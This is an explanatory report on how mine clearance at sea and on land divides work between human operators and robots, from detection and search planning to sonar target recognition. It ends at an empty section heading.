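# Human operators of mine-clearing robots on land and under water: which decisions stay with people

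## How mines are cleared and where robots enter the work

Mine clearance means finding mines in the sea or in the ground and destroying or disarming them so that ships, vehicles and people can pass. It has always put people near explosives. Sailors take ships into minefields, divers inspect objects detected by sonar, and soldiers search for buried mines with detectors and probes. Armed forces now use robots for part of this work. Some tow sonar through mined water, some record images of the seabed from above, and some carry the charge that destroys the mine.

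All of these machines have human operators, meaning anyone who steers, tasks or supervises a robot or interprets its data. An operator may work from a ship well outside the minefield and may see the data only after the vehicle returns. The division of work between operator and robot changes from step to step. For example, a vehicle may steer itself but still need people to tell a mine from a boulder and to order the explosion.

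### Mines at sea and on land

Sea mines differ in where they sit and what sets them off. The National Research Council's *Oceanography and Mine Warfare* (2000) describes three types by position: bottom mines lie on the seabed, usually in shallow water; moored mines float at a chosen depth on a cable; and drifting mines move with the current. A contact mine explodes when a ship strikes it. An influence mine, now the most common type, has sensors for sound, magnetic or electric fields, or water pressure, and explodes when their readings match a passing ship.

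Iran's stock illustrates the range of naval mines. *Guide To Iran's Naval Mines* (Sutton, 2026) describes the Maham-1, a moored mine with contact horns; the Maham-3, which is moored in water up to 100 metres deep and fires on the sound of a ship; and the Maham-2, which lies on the bottom with a 320-kilogram charge. The Maham-2 can stay inert for several days after laying, and its counter can let a set number of ships pass before it fires. Scott Savitz, a mine-warfare specialist at the research organisation RAND, explains in RAND's *Clearing Mines in the Strait of Hormuz* (2026) that bottom mines are also harder to find than moored ones.

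Landmines are simpler to set off and often harder to find. The US armed forces' joint manual on mines and obstacles, *JP 3-15* (2016), separates persistent mines from scatterable ones. Persistent mines stay live indefinitely, and many fire under pressure or on contact. Troops usually lay them in a pattern, which makes them easier to record. Aircraft, artillery and ground dispensers spread scatterable mines without such a pattern. US models self-destruct after four hours to 15 days, but the manual warns troops to expect live munitions after that time. Improvised explosive devices, which fighters build from whatever is available, follow no standard design, so a searcher cannot rely on a known shape or metal content.

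### From a mark on the sonar to an explosion

Navies use the term mine countermeasures for everything they do to find, avoid, sweep or destroy mines. When they hunt mines one at a time, the work runs through four steps:

1. **Detection:** noticing that something in the sensor data may be a mine.
2. **Classification:** sorting the object into mine-like or not mine-like.
3. **Identification:** confirming, usually at close range, that a mine-like object is a mine, and of what type.
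4. **Neutralisation:** making the mine harmless, usually by exploding a charge beside it.

A mine-like contact is an object that has passed the classification step but not the identification step. Investigating these contacts takes most of the labour, because so many objects on the seabed resemble mines. According to the National Research Council, US planners put seabed in their worst class for clutter when it held more than 40 harmless mine-like objects per square nautical mile. An enemy can cheaply add to the work by dropping empty barrels among the mines, because the hunters must investigate every barrel.

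The steps also use different sensing methods. Sonar can cover a wide strip of seabed but shows an object mainly as an echo and a shadow. Identifying the object requires a camera, a diver or a finer sensor at close range. A minehunting team therefore has to collect information at least twice, first over the whole area and then, more slowly, at each contact.

Even after every known mine has been destroyed, there is always some residual risk, the chance that the search missed others. *JP 3-15* therefore defines the aim of clearing a sea area as removing as many mines as possible and reducing the danger to an acceptable level. Vianello and Giorguli, two retired members of the Italian Navy, add in *Why Modern Navies Still Need a Mine Countermeasures Force* that shipowners and insurers need assurance before traffic returns. The case of Hormuz supports their point. Ships stayed away while the number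 of mines laid there was in dispute, although an estimate relayed in Axios' *How Iran mining the Strait of Hormuz could threaten the world* (2026) put it at just ten.

Clearance follows a looser sequence on land. Under the US Army manual *FM 3-19.4*, soldiers search with detection equipment, by eye or by probing the soil, then report suspected mines and mark their locations. Specialists in explosive ordnance disposal (EOD), who make bombs, shells, mines and improvised devices safe, deal with them afterwards. On land, the term "discrimination" usually covers both classification and identification. When a detector sounds, someone has to establish whether a mine or a nail set it off. Often that means uncovering the object, so a person who identifies a landmine by hand is already within reach of it.

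### Hunting, sweeping and breaching

Besides hunting, crews can open a passage by sweeping, which treats a whole strip of water at once without first finding out what is in it. *JP 3-15* describes two methods of sweeping. In mechanical sweeping, a ship or helicopter tows cables that cut the moorings of mines, which then float up for divers to destroy. In influence sweeping, the towed device gives off signals like those of a ship, which make influence mines explode under it.

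During an influence sweep, any discrimination is done by the mine's own mechanism, not by the operator, and mine designers have worked on it for decades. The Italian MP-80, one of the mines in the National Research Council's survey, uses microprocessors to tell a real target from a countermeasure. Ship counters are a cruder defense against sweeping. If the counter is set to ignore ten ships, the mine is still ready to fire after ten convincing passes of the sweep. A sweep also achieves nothing if it arrives before the arming delay has run out. In each case, the operator sees the same quiet water as over a seabed with no mines.

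Both the National Research Council and the joint manual prefer hunting where conditions allow it. Hunters face less risk than sweepers, cover the area more thoroughly and do not have to match their equipment to the firing mechanism of each mine. However, hunting is slower, especially on a cluttered bottom. The choice also depends on the order of work. Sweeping while divers are down endangers them, but a helicopter that first sweeps shallow moored mines and sensitive influence mines makes the water safer for the ships that follow.

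Breaching is the land equivalent of sweeping. Troops force a lane through a minefield, typically in close combat. They detect the field, breach or bypass it, mark the lane and prove it safe. A plough that pushes the soil aside, or an explosive line detonated along the lane, acts on mines and stones alike. Clearing, as the joint manual uses the term, aims to remove the mines from an area or route and generally takes place away from enemy fire. It is slower, and according to the manual, detection systems are imperfect and neutralisation systems only partly effective.

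A sweeping or breaching robot can replace a vehicle's crew almost entirely without taking over the hardest judgement in mine clearance, which is whether a particular object is a mine. Nobody makes that judgement during a sweep, with or without a crew.

### The robots

Savitz points out that ships clearing mines move slowly and in predictable patterns, and have little means of defending themselves. This makes them easy targets, on top of the danger from the mines, and is the main reason for sending something else in their place. *Unmanned Vehicles (UV) In Mine Countermeasures* (2000), a Naval Research Advisory Committee study for the US Navy, found that no single vehicle could do the whole job and recommended a family of them.

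A remotely operated vehicle (ROV) is an underwater robot that a person pilots, usually through a cable. An early example is the Mine Neutralization Vehicle, which US Navy minehunting ships lower into the water once sonar has found a contact. An autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV) has no pilot and follows or alters its plan by itself. One current type is the REMUS 600. *Iran claims US underwater drone seizure* (Stephen N R, 2026) reports that Iran said it had seized one in the Strait of Hormuz.

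An unmanned surface vehicle (USV) is a boat with no crew aboard. Such boats can tow a minehunting sonar or minesweeping gear. The US Navy has one that tows the Unmanned Influence Sweep System, and DefenseScoop shows it returning to its mother ship, USS Manchester, during operational tests in June 2021. The land equivalent is the unmanned ground vehicle (UGV). Most UGVs descend from the Wheelbarrow, a small electric vehicle that British Army bomb-disposal soldiers began driving up to suspect cars in Northern Ireland in 1972.

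The choice of vehicle depends largely on water depth. The committee judged that surface and underwater vehicles could cover water at least 40 feet (12 metres) deep. Between 40 and 10 feet, where the Navy relied on divers and trained dolphins, it foresaw a mixture of aircraft, boats, underwater vehicles at the deeper end and seabed crawlers at the shallower end. In water less than 10 feet deep and on the beach, it saw a role only for aircraft and ground vehicles. In 2000 the Navy had no means of dealing with mines in the surf and no uncrewed vehicle that could locate buried mines.

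These vehicles differ in how much they do without a person. The Wheelbarrow and the Mine Neutralization Vehicle are teleoperated, meaning that a person controls them remotely and continuously, and they do little on their own. A semi-autonomous vehicle performs some functions by itself but needs a person's input or approval for others. An uncrewed boat that holds its programmed course until a supervisor orders a change is semi-autonomous. An AUV running a survey out of radio contact is autonomous, at least in its steering.

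That last qualification is needed nearly everywhere. Gulf News' *Hormuz mine war* calls the US Navy's AN/AQS-20C an autonomous minehunting sonar, but the sonar is towed by a boat and doesn't steer its own course. "Autonomous" might refer to the absence of a crew, the boat's navigation or the handling of the sonar data, which are separate achievements.

### Automation, stage by stage

Engineers have tried to classify autonomy with numbered levels. The National Research Council's *Autonomous Vehicles in Support of Naval Operations* (2005) reviewed several such scales, including a ten-level one from the US Army and a four-level one from a programme for uncrewed combat aircraft. In the four-level scale, level 1 is supposedly manual operation, in which the operator directs everything, though the aircraft still flies itself. At level 2 the system recommends actions and prompts the operator for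 decisions, and at level 3 it acts by itself unless the operator overrides it. Level 4 is full autonomy. The council's committee concluded that no single number can completely describe a vehicle's autonomy, because a mission consists of many activities and the degree of autonomy may differ between them.

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work that people and machines share into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying the action out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree, so a robot's autonomy needs to be described separately for each one.

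Mine clearance fits the scheme well. A survey AUV collects sonar images with nobody at the controls, so its information acquisition is highly automated. How much of the analysis is automated varies by vehicle. Gulf News' *Hormuz Strait tensions* notes that some AUVs flag suspicious objects themselves using automatic target recognition, software that detects and classifies mine-like objects. Its accuracy depends on the seabed and the sensor. Other AUVs only record data, which specialists study after the vehicle returns, a step navies call post-mission analysis. Operators can therefore have very different work to do even when their AUVs have the same hull and sonar. Neither kind of AUV decides whether to destroy a contact, and a vehicle built only for survey has no means of destroying one.

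The sweeping boat does not analyse individual mines. Planners choose its track and signals in advance, and the equipment then carries out the action continuously, so a mine may explode without anyone having decided to destroy that particular mine. With a piloted ROV, a person guides all four stages through the cable.

Parasuraman and colleagues proposed the model to help designers decide what to automate, and they warned that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) reports a measured example from aviation. In one condition, a computer located and identified the target while the pilot kept control of weapon release; other conditions were fully manual or fully automated. Tracking error was highest under manual control, but pilots who kept the release decision responded faster on a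 monitoring task than pilots under full automation. The result favours leaving the final release with a person on performance grounds alone. However, events move quickly in flying, whereas operators can take more time over a mine on the seabed. The faster responses also do not show that an operator would catch a computer's mistaken identification.

Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to the human-factors researcher Kaber, agree with him that models of types and levels of automation may not describe what operators do in complex systems outside the laboratory, and that the models' predictions often fail there. This is a good reason not to use a diagram of stages to predict workload or error rates. The criticism matters less when the model is used to describe who does what, because that depends on how the equipment works.

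In *Mine Countermeasures and Hydrographic Capability*, a statement of work dated 9 May 2018, the UK Ministry of Defence asked a contractor to list every function that the ministry's future uncrewed systems could perform, naming "detect, classify, identify, dispose, neutralise", and to show which could run autonomously. The contractor was then to define generic UK levels of autonomy and assign each current, required and desired function to one of them, with reasons. The ministry suggested a matrix, and the points to weigh included how much human interaction a function needs, how complex it is, and whether it is too sensitive to entrust to a machine.

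A matrix of functions against levels avoids the single number that the American committee had rejected, but it divides the work differently from Parasuraman and colleagues. Their stages are general, and one naval function can contain several of them. For example, to identify a contact, a person or machine must steer a camera to it, interpret the picture and decide what the contact is.

The ministry also wanted to know which activities must have human control for reasons of law, safety or the rules of engagement, and gave detonating explosives as an example. The definitions of the levels and the matrix were core work, due in August 2018. The studies of legal constraints, including which functions people must perform, were optional work that the ministry could order for January 2019. A navy working in that order could settle its machines' capabilities before deciding which of them it was allowed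 to use.

### The starting point

Measuring what robots have changed requires knowing how the work was done before them. At sea the natural baseline is the US Navy's Avenger class, a wooden ship under a fibreglass skin with a crew of 84. Forecast International's *Strait of Hormuz Under Threat of Mines* (2026) records that the four Avengers in Bahrain left service only in September 2025, when littoral combat ships, coastal warships that carry uncrewed mine-clearing equipment, replaced them. Four others were still serving in March 2026. On land the baseline is the Wheelbarrow as it was within a few years of its introduction, when it had a television camera and a disruptor, a device that breaks a bomb apart before it can function.

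Both already kept some people at a distance from the explosive. The cable let the operator see and work remotely, but people still made every decision in the table below.

| Function | Crewed minehunter (Avenger class) | Early bomb-disposal robot (Wheelbarrow) |
|---|---|---|
| Planning the search | Mine-warfare staff and crew, who set the tracks and their spacing | No search by the robot; a witness or patrol has reported the device |
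| Steering | Crew on the bridge; a pilot aboard for the neutralisation vehicle | Operator, through a cable |
| Detection | Sonar operator | Witness, patrol or search team |
| Classification | Sonar operator | Operator, from reports and the camera picture |
| Identification | Vehicle pilot by video, or a diver | Operator by camera, or in person |
| Placing the charge | Vehicle pilot or diver | Operator, who drives the disruptor to the device and aims it |
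| Firing | Crew, on command | Operator, by remote command |

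## Steering the vehicle and deciding where to search

Of the functions in the table above, steering is the one people have most often handed over to machines. It involves working out where the vehicle is, avoiding obstacles, following a path, and recovering from faults such as a lost radio link. The Wheelbarrow's operator did all four tasks while watching a television picture, whereas a survey AUV does them unsupervised.

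Choosing the path is a separate job from steering. An AUV can hold its track to within a metre and still miss mines, because the tracks are too far apart or the sonar performs badly on that kind of seabed.

### Driving by camera

The operator of a teleoperated UGV drives by camera, usually without feeling the vehicle tilt or slip. The camera also shows less than a driver would see from the cab. A long lens gives detail but cuts off the sides of the scene, while a very short one shows more of the scene but distorts it. In a driving trial of 3.5, 6 and 12 millimetre lenses, operators drove fastest and most accurately with the 6 millimetre lens on five of the six parts of the course.

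Delay harms steering more than the camera's narrow view does. The picture takes time to reach the operator, and the steering command takes time to travel back. At 20 kilometres per hour, a vehicle moves almost three metres during a half-second delay, so the operator is always steering by an out-of-date picture. Operators usually overcorrect as a result. They turn, see no response, turn further, and then have to undo a swerve.

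In one simulator experiment, a delay of 900 milliseconds lengthened driving time by up to 205% on a road course and up to 147% off road, and increased oscillation from overcorrection by up to 718%. Other experiments found that driving begins to worsen at a delay of around 300 milliseconds. *Evaluating Mobility Performance of Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (Cole, Crean and colleagues, 2024) pools simulator data from three vehicle types, three courses and delays of up to one second to derive formulas for how much speed and lane-keeping accuracy an operator loses as the delay grows. Engineers can use these formulas as a benchmark for vehicles that drive themselves. None of this driving took place in a minefield, where a breaching charge clears a lane about as wide as a vehicle. A swerve that adds a few seconds on a test course could put a wheel outside that lane.

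Engineers can compensate for the delay by capping the vehicle's speed as the delay grows, stopping the vehicle when the video and commands are too far out of sync, or showing on the screen where it will be once it has carried out the commands already sent. Some of the delay is also avoidable. Engineers stopped one UGV controlled over the internet from sending video whenever it had no working connection, and the average delay fell from 409 to 185 milliseconds.

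A radio link can also fail altogether, behind a hill or under jamming. The British WEEVIL system, a full-width mine plough on a Warrior armoured vehicle, avoids radio. One person drives it through a fibre-optic cable from more than four kilometres away, according to Shephard Media's *Pearson Engineering remote mine-clearance system ploughs on*. Colour and infrared cameras give the operator an all-round view. The UK Ministry of Defence tested the plough in 2025 to inform the army's future equipment. The cable can't be jammed, but it ties the vehicle to its starting point, and a shell or a passing tracked vehicle can cut it.

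### Waypoints and robotic breaching

A vehicle that steers itself between points the operator marks on a map relies far less on the radio link. In the U.S. Army's *Innovating warfighting*, a combat engineer named Chubb described giving a vehicle tested in 2026 a GPS point, after which "it does the rest". Where the ground became too narrow or difficult, the soldier took over with a hand controller. The operator therefore drives the hardest stretches, with the same camera and delay, perhaps after several minutes of not driving.

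Such a vehicle can also come back without help if the control link drops. It records its route on the way out and retraces it until contact resumes. This is also useful in a minefield because the vehicle has already crossed that route without setting anything off. However, jamming can block the GPS signal as well as the control link, and then the vehicle needs cameras, laser scanners or motion sensors to work out where it is.

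Breaching suits this kind of steering because the destination is known and nobody has to pick out individual mines. The US Army's standard tool is the Mine Clearing Line Charge, a rocket-drawn explosive line that troops fire across the minefield from a trailer. According to Army Recognition's *US Army to test new RACER robot breacher*, the line is 350 feet (107 metres) long and clears a lane roughly 100 metres long. The launcher has to stand 65 to 95 metres from the minefield, so an autonomous vehicle must tow the trailer towards it, stop within that 30-metre band and point the launcher along the intended lane.

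US forces tried versions of this several times in 2025 and 2026:

- An uncrewed Ripsaw M5 fitted out by the company Overland AI towed a line charge to an obstacle, in a demonstration that The Washington Times (2026) describes.
- On 14 April 2026, at Fort Drum, the 10th Mountain Division used an autonomous vehicle built from a Ford F-250 pickup to lay and detonate a line of slurry explosive against a simulated minefield, as reported in Army Recognition's *U.S. Army tests autonomous SLICE mine-breaching system*.
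- The same month, at Fort Polk, a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division sent drones and UGVs against mock defences while its soldiers waited behind. Breaking Defense (2026) calls this a robotic combined arms breach.
- In August, an exercise at Fort Bragg put autonomous trucks, robotic breaching equipment and mine-detection systems to work on one problem, according to the U.S. Army's *XVIII Airborne Corps Tests Emerging Autonomous Attritable Systems for Today’s Battlefield*.

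These were exercises on training ranges, where the enemy was not shooting at the vehicles. Colonel Ryan Bell, who commanded the brigade at Fort Polk, said in DefenseScoop's *101st Airborne unit put ‘steel’ between soldiers and the breach* that soldiers still had to be able to fight without the technology.

The Army was also still choosing suppliers, and on 8 July 2026 it announced four companies for its Engineer Autonomous Breaching Capability: Caterpillar, Forterra, IDV USA and Overland AI (John, 2026). Their vehicles are to work under "beyond-line-of-sight autonomous control" (Breaking Defense, 2026). Without a direct radio link to the operator, such a vehicle would have to do more of its own driving or rely on relays. The U.S. Army's *Autonomous Breaching System will surpass legacy systems to enhance breaching operations* describes another project, the Autonomous Breaching System, which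 combines on-board mine detection with neutralisation. Steering would then depend on detection, since the vehicle could act on the mines it finds instead of blasting a whole strip.

### Steering under water

Radio barely works in the sea because salt water conducts electricity. A radio wave sets up currents in the water and loses its energy within a short distance. At a frequency of one megahertz, the signal falls to about 37% of its strength with every 25 centimetres, so nothing usable remains ten metres down. The higher frequencies that carry video and GPS fade even faster. Very low frequencies reach deeper but carry too little data for a picture.

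Operators can communicate with an underwater vehicle by cable or by sound. An ROV's cable carries live video up and commands down with almost no delay, so a pilot can hold the vehicle beside a suspected mine and look at it from several sides. But the cable limits how far the vehicle can go and creates drag in a current, and a pilot has to steer for the whole dive. These limits are tolerable for inspecting one contact, but they make an ROV poorly suited to surveying many square kilometres.

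Sound travels a long way under water, but at only about 1,500 metres per second, so a question to an AUV three kilometres away and its reply take four seconds in total. Acoustic modems also carry very little data, enough for short reports but not for live sonar images. *Fully Automated MCM Missions with Heterogeneous Autonomous Assets During REP(MUS)22 and DYMS22* (Pailhas, Furfaro and colleagues, 2023) describes trials off Portugal in September 2022 in which the survey vehicle MUSCLE sent its status, its position and possible detections to a command system on the surface. The paper comes from CMRE, NATO's maritime research centre in La Spezia, which operates the vehicle. Someone who receives such reports can tell that the AUV is running and roughly what it has found, but cannot check the quality of the sonar images.

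An AUV on a pre-set track needs little supervision, but if the sea floor turns out rougher than expected, people find out at post-mission analysis and have to send the vehicle down again. An AUV that replans can add or move tracks during the dive based on its sonar data. Because it may do so when nobody can see the data or approve the change, any human approval has to come beforehand, as rules about when the vehicle may alter its plan and how far it may stray.

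Without GPS, an AUV must also track its own position. It measures its speed over the seabed with sound and its turns with motion sensors, then adds up the movements, so errors accumulate with distance. BIONDo, CMRE's second vehicle in the trials, had to return to contacts that MUSCLE had found. Pailhas and colleagues give its drift in a straight line as at best 0.04% of the distance travelled, which would be 40 centimetres per kilometre, but their example uses four metres per kilometre. After five kilometres, the vehicle would be two metres off by the smaller figure and 20 metres off by the larger, which could leave the contact out of range of its acoustic camera. The camera reaches 15 metres at most, or five metres at its sharpest setting.

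### A boat within sight of its ship

The US Navy's minehunting USV, which operates from littoral combat ships, has not been easy to supervise, even though USVs stay on the surface and can use both radio and GPS. Its radio needs a clear line of sight to the ship. Captain Scott Hattaway, who directs the Navy's mine countermeasures technical division, acknowledged this limit in Naval News' *Update on the U.S. Navy’s Littoral Combat Ship Mine Countermeasures Mission Package*. The boat is also less effective in heavy seas, and the data traffic between its sensors and the operator strains the radio link.

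The Earth's curvature partly limits the radio link between the ship and the boat. The radio horizon in kilometres is roughly 4.1 times the sum of the square roots of the two antenna heights in metres. For illustration, with antennas at 25 metres on the ship and three metres on the boat, the horizon is about 28 kilometres. The working range can be much shorter, because waves block signals to and from a low antenna and sending sonar data requires a strong signal. Hattaway proposes lifting an antenna hundreds of feet on a drone, with the Starlink satellite network as a backup. Raising the ship's end of the link to 100 metres would extend the horizon to about 48 kilometres.

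In the meantime, the ship has to stay near its boat. Spendley and Johnston's *Demining Hormuz* reports on a mid-2025 Navy briefing obtained by its publisher, the investigative outlet Hunterbrook, and says that the short range forces the ship to work near or inside minefields. Military Times' *The US has counter-mine ships homeported in the Middle East* (2026) confirms the need for line of sight but assumes the ship will stay outside the mined area, which shortens the boat's reach into it. Either way, a commander has to trade the safety of the ship's crew against the area the boat can search. In an earlier report, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, DOT&E, found that the ships had trouble keeping contact with a previous minehunting vehicle, and that their communications could not support identifying bottom mines beyond the horizon.

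According to Spendley and Johnston, the briefing also covers a minehunting boat that ran off near Mexican territorial waters during an exercise with USS Tulsa off San Diego, and the ship could not recover it. They do not say whether the radio, the steering or something else failed, or what became of the boat. The officer they quote said that the practice minefield lies a mile north of the maritime border and that there was "a good chance" a vehicle would drift or go off by itself, which describes a risk rather than an actual loss. The officer also called the vehicle a "UUV", which is an underwater vehicle. Naval News and Military Times confirm the limited range but do not mention a runaway, and the Pentagon declined to comment to Hunterbrook. The incident is plausible, but the evidence is one outlet's account of one briefing.

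The briefing also reports that on several missions the sonar recorded nothing, and the crew found out only in post-mission analysis. This may matter more for everyday supervision, because an operator can be in radio contact with a boat that is on course and still not notice that its sonar is recording nothing. Crews responded by shortening missions, which limits how much searching one failure can waste but gives up some of the endurance that makes an uncrewed boat useful. Even without these problems, each mission needs hours of maintenance and calibration.

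According to DOT&E's *Littoral Combat Ship (LCS)*, the U.S. Navy is working on the boat's communications range, endurance and post-mission analysis, but the Navy ran no operational tests of the minehunting equipment in fiscal year 2025. When the Navy described the programme, it had received nine of the boats and was aiming for 48.

### From a detection curve to a search plan

A search plan begins with an estimate of the probability, P, that the sonar system will detect and correctly classify a mine at a given sideways distance, y, from the vehicle's track. Navies call this the P(y) curve. For a side-looking sonar, the curve starts near zero because the sonar has a blind strip directly beneath the vehicle, called the nadir gap. The curve then rises, stays high for some distance and falls at long range.

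Track spacing follows from the curve. As a simplified example, suppose a sonar finds 80% of mines between 10 and 50 metres on either side and none elsewhere. With tracks 100 metres apart, a fifth of the ground lies in blind strips, so the expected share of mines found is 80% of those on the remaining four-fifths, or 64% of the total. This share is the percentage clearance, provided that someone then removes every mine found. Halving the spacing to 50 metres doubles the distance the vehicle must travel. It also raises expected clearance to about 90%, because each blind strip is now within range of a neighbouring track and the sonar covers 60% of the ground twice.

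The gain from a second pass depends on whether the two passes are independent, meaning that a miss on the first makes a miss on the second no more likely. If each pass finds a mine with probability 0.8, one pass leaves 20% of the mines and two independent passes leave 4% (0.2 × 0.2). On a real seabed the passes are often not independent, because the boulders or sand ripples that hid a mine the first time are still there.

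Suppose that 80% of the mines lie on smooth ground, where a pass finds 95% of them, and 20% on rough ground, where a pass finds only 20%. The average for a single pass is still 80%. Even if repeat passes over the same kind of ground are independent, the results soon part company with the simple calculation:

| Passes | Mines left if every pass finds 80% everywhere | Mines left on the mixed seabed |
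|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 13% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10% |

In a field of 50 mines, two passes would leave six or seven instead of two, nearly all of them on the rough ground. A third pass over the whole area would mostly search ground with hardly any mines left. An average clearance figure doesn't show this, but a residual-risk map does. The map divides the area into cells and gives, for each one, the probability that every pass so far would have missed a mine there.

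Older planning programs could not make much use of such detail. Pailhas and colleagues describe one, MCM EXPERT, that treats the area as a uniform channel and analyses a single cross-section of it. The planner that CMRE tested off Portugal works on a two-dimensional grid. It uses the whole P(y) curve, allows for the nadir gap, and can include earlier surveys of the same water. It improves a set of tracks using a form of simulated annealing, which makes many small random changes and sometimes accepts a worse arrangement so that it can find a better one later. It produces both the tracks and a map of predicted performance.

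CMRE used the planner whenever it sent MUSCLE to inspect a box of seabed during the trials. The team could keep the tracks evenly spaced or let the program vary the gaps between them. Alongside ATR, the vehicle ran software that classified the seabed and computed a residual-risk map from the sonar data. The trials demonstrated that the whole chain could run at sea. Pailhas and colleagues do not compare the clearance the planner predicted with the share of targets the vehicle found, so the accuracy of the predictions remains unknown.

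A person still has to set the planning program's goal. CMRE's program can minimise the average probability of missing a mine or spread coverage evenly. Minimising the average may leave one corner poorly searched if the search time would lower the average more elsewhere. That may suit a survey to find out whether an area has been mined at all. In a shipping channel, where every vessel passes over the same ground, a single poorly searched strip could matter more than the average.

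### Returning to difficult ground

A map of where the detector performs badly would let an AUV spend its remaining time there. The difficulty is that nobody knows how many real mines a detector has just missed. SeeByte, a company in Edinburgh that writes software for AUVs, gets round this by adding mines whose positions it knows. Guerneve, Loizou and colleagues (2024), in *Terrain characterisation for online adaptability of automated sonar processing*, describe the method, which runs in these steps:

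1. The software estimates the shape of the seabed from the sonar image and places a three-dimensional model of a mine on it.
2. It calculates the echo and shadow that the object would produce, then uses a neural network to make the result look like a real image from that sonar.
3. The ordinary detector searches the altered image, and the software records which simulated mines it finds.
4. The software repeats this with mines in other random positions and averages the results into a map of detection probability.

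The process takes half a second to a minute per sonar image of 1,000 pings, fast enough to run on the vehicle during a mission. An operator sets the lowest acceptable detection rate in advance. SeeByte's control software, Neptune, marks the areas that fall below that rate, and the AUV goes back over them at the end of the mission.

In the published example, patches of marine growth and ground far from the vehicle, where shadows lengthen, got low scores on the map, as experienced sonar operators would expect. The example of a planned return comes from a simulated mission, and Guerneve and colleagues do not report how many extra mines a second visit finds. They found that difficulty depends on the direction of view, so a full assessment needs two passes at right angles. This matters for the independence problem because a mine that a ripple hides from one side may be visible from another. Changing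 direction will not help with a mine that has sunk into mud or one that looks nothing like the model used in the test.

The same team also tried using human judgement of the seabed. Software groups small patches of sonar image by texture, and an operator looks at typical examples from each group and labels it as, say, flat sand, ripples or marine growth. The AUV then applies those labels by itself. On six simulated seabeds, the sorting was 85% precise. The operator's work takes little time and is done before the dive, while the operator can still communicate with the AUV.

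In AFCEA's *Full Speed Ahead For Autonomous Countermine Technologies*, from about 2017, Jason Stack of the US Office of Naval Research said that a machine must detect when unfamiliar conditions have degraded its performance so far "that it needs human assistance". SeeByte's method can detect this, at least in the conditions its simulated mines can represent. The vehicle then makes another pass instead of asking a person for help, because it has little or no means of contacting anyone under water.

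### What people still set

Automatic planners work out the vehicle's search path, but people set the goals and limits of the search. They draw the boundary of the area and set the time available. They also choose between average and even coverage, set the detection rate below which ground must be searched again, and decide how much residual risk to accept. US crews have software for this work, including the Mine Warfare and Environmental Decision Aids Library, which the Navy lists among the programs in its minehunting package.

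Machines may also take over some of these choices. In the 2022 trials, vehicles and command posts from several nations exchanged tasks in a shared message format designed for very weak communication links. A central planner can use the format to assign a search to a particular vehicle, but vehicles can also use it to take on unassigned tasks. People would then define the tasks without choosing which vehicle does each one.

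The decision to stop searching is harder to hand over to software. Each further pass removes fewer mines than the one before. Whether leaving 4% of the mines is acceptable depends on what will sail through, how urgently it has to pass and what else the vehicle could be doing. Planning software can show the risk that would remain after another six hours of searching, but it cannot calculate what those six hours are worth to the commander.

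The commander also depends on the detection rate used to produce the map. If the plan assumes that each pass finds 80% of the mines but the true rate is 60%, two independent passes leave 16% of the mines in place while the display shows 4%. Connell and Walberg (2025), in *Don’t Sweep Minesweepers Under the Rug*, describe a similar problem in Pentagon tests of the Navy's helicopter-borne minehunting equipment. In some scenarios, the equipment detected and classified a smaller share of mines than existing systems, which would probably have led commanders to underestimate the risk to ships using the cleared water. In others, it raised so many false alarms that crews had to make additional passes.

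## Finding mines in sonar images

The detection rate in a search plan depends on the sonar and on who or what picks out the mines in its images. For decades experts did this by eye. *Semisynthetic Versus Real-World Sonar Training Data for the Classification of Mine-Like Objects* (Barngrover, Kastner and Belongie, 2014) describes the task as tedious. Automatic target recognition (ATR) software can now make the first pass. It is fast and doesn't tire, but it makes far more mistakes on some seabeds than on others, and people have to decide how many mistakes to accept.

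### Echo and shadow

A side-scan sonar sends pulses of sound to both sides of the vehicle and records the echoes. Each pulse produces one line of the image, in which later echoes appear further from the vehicle's track. The lines build up into a picture of the seabed as the vehicle moves forward. An object standing on the bottom returns a strong echo, which shows as a bright patch. It also blocks the sound from reaching the seabed behind it, which leaves a dark shadow.

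An operator can often learn more from an object's shadow than from its echo, because the shadow's outline follows the object's profile and its length depends on the object's height. If the sonar is H metres above a flat seabed and an object h metres tall lies x metres to one side, the shadow is xh/(H − h) metres long. With the sonar 10 metres up, a mine half a metre tall casts a shadow about 1 metre long at a distance of 20 metres and about 2.6 metres long at 50 metres. An operator who measures the shadow can work out the object's height and rule out anything much too tall or too flat to be a mine. The formula fails on sloping or rippled ground, and a mine that has sunk into mud casts little or no shadow.

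Side-scan images lose detail with distance because the beam spreads. A beam half a degree wide covers about 17 centimetres of seabed along the track at a range of 20 metres, but 87 centimetres at 100 metres. A mine half a metre across would span about three beam widths at 20 metres and less than one at 100 metres.

Synthetic aperture sonar avoids this by combining many pulses. The moving vehicle receives echoes from the same patch of seabed at a series of positions, and software adds them together as though one very long sonar had recorded them. A more distant patch stays in the beam for more pulses, so the sonar's effective length grows with range and the detail stays roughly constant. The vehicle's position at each pulse must be measured to within a small fraction of the sound's wavelength, often a millimetre or less. If a current pushes the vehicle about and the software can't correct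 for it, the image smears.

### From the recording to a list of contacts

Once software has built the image, a detector searches it for unusual spots, such as strong echoes, and cuts out a small picture around each one. A classifier then scores each cut-out for how mine-like it is. Those that score above a set threshold go on a list of mine-like contacts, with their positions. Some newer programs detect and classify in a single step.

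In post-mission analysis, an operator looks at the image around each listed contact and accepts or rejects the contact. SeeByte's *ATR System* describes the company's software as an "assist tool" for this stage and names the US, UK, Dutch, Belgian, Australian and New Zealand navies as customers. The operator may also notice a mine that the software missed, but only by scrolling through the whole recording rather than opening just the listed contacts.

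ATR can also run on the vehicle during the dive, which makes the results small enough to send. A sonar image of one square kilometre of seabed, with pixels five centimetres wide, has 400 million pixels, or 3.2 billion bits at one byte per pixel. An acoustic modem sending 1,000 bits per second would need 37 days to transmit it, but only 80 seconds to transmit a cut-out of 100 by 100 pixels. People could check contacts while the vehicle was still searching, although they would see only what the software had picked out.

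Commercial surveyors are moving toward this approach. In November 2026, the Californian company Bedrock Ocean Exploration announced that its AUVs now run ATR on board to pick out debris and other objects on the seafloor, while people review the contacts in real time. This is the company's own account, reported in Seapower Magazine's *Bedrock Ocean Exploration Launches Onboard Automated Target Recognition with Real-Time Human Review* (2026).

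### Hits, misses and false alarms

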